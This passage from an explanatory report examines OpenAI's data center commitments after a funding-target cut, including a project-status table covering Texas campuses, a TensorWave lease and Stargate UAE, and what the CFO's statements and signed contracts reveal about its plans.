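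The chips and buildings are also real, and other companies could use them. In September OpenAI was still calling its computing capacity "very insufficient", according to a headline by 鲍 and a colleague. As long as other AI companies are short of capacity too, a supplier that loses OpenAI as a customer can rent to them. But if demand for AI turned out to be weak, those companies would probably need less capacity as well.

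For the autumn round, the complaint applies more to OpenAI's valuation than to the amount of computing it will get, because a lease from an investor provides the same capacity as any other lease. If much of the $11 billion came from investors who also hoped to supply OpenAI, the round is weaker evidence that a fund with no such interest would invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

### Data center projects since the cut

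OpenAI has kept signing contracts since it lowered its target. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI agreed on 16 November to take 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's chips. That is more than twice the capacity of the first stage of Stargate UAE. On 20 November, Oracle confirmed that two large campuses in Texas were going ahead.

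| Project | Latest status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Nearly complete | 20 November |
| Shackelford, Texas | All permits granted; Nvidia servers due within weeks | 20 November |
| TensorWave | New six-year contract for 457 megawatts | 16 November |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | Expected to operate in 2026 | 26 October |
| New Mexico | Under construction | September |
| Later phases of the UAE campus | Under revision, probably at several sites | September |

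The revision in the Emirates is the only reported change of plan in the table. It began because of the war, months before the funding cut.

In her CNBC interview of 6 November, Friar also said that OpenAI would keep investing in data centers and that "the demand for AI is real". She was still trying to raise $9 billion and was unlikely to announce cuts, so the contracts and building sites are better evidence of OpenAI's plans. They support her account so far, but most of these projects were under way long before October and would have continued for a while even if OpenAI had become more cautious.

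OpenAI could also slow down without canceling anything, by not signing contracts for some of the $242 billion in planned spending. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because an unsigned contract usually leaves no public record.
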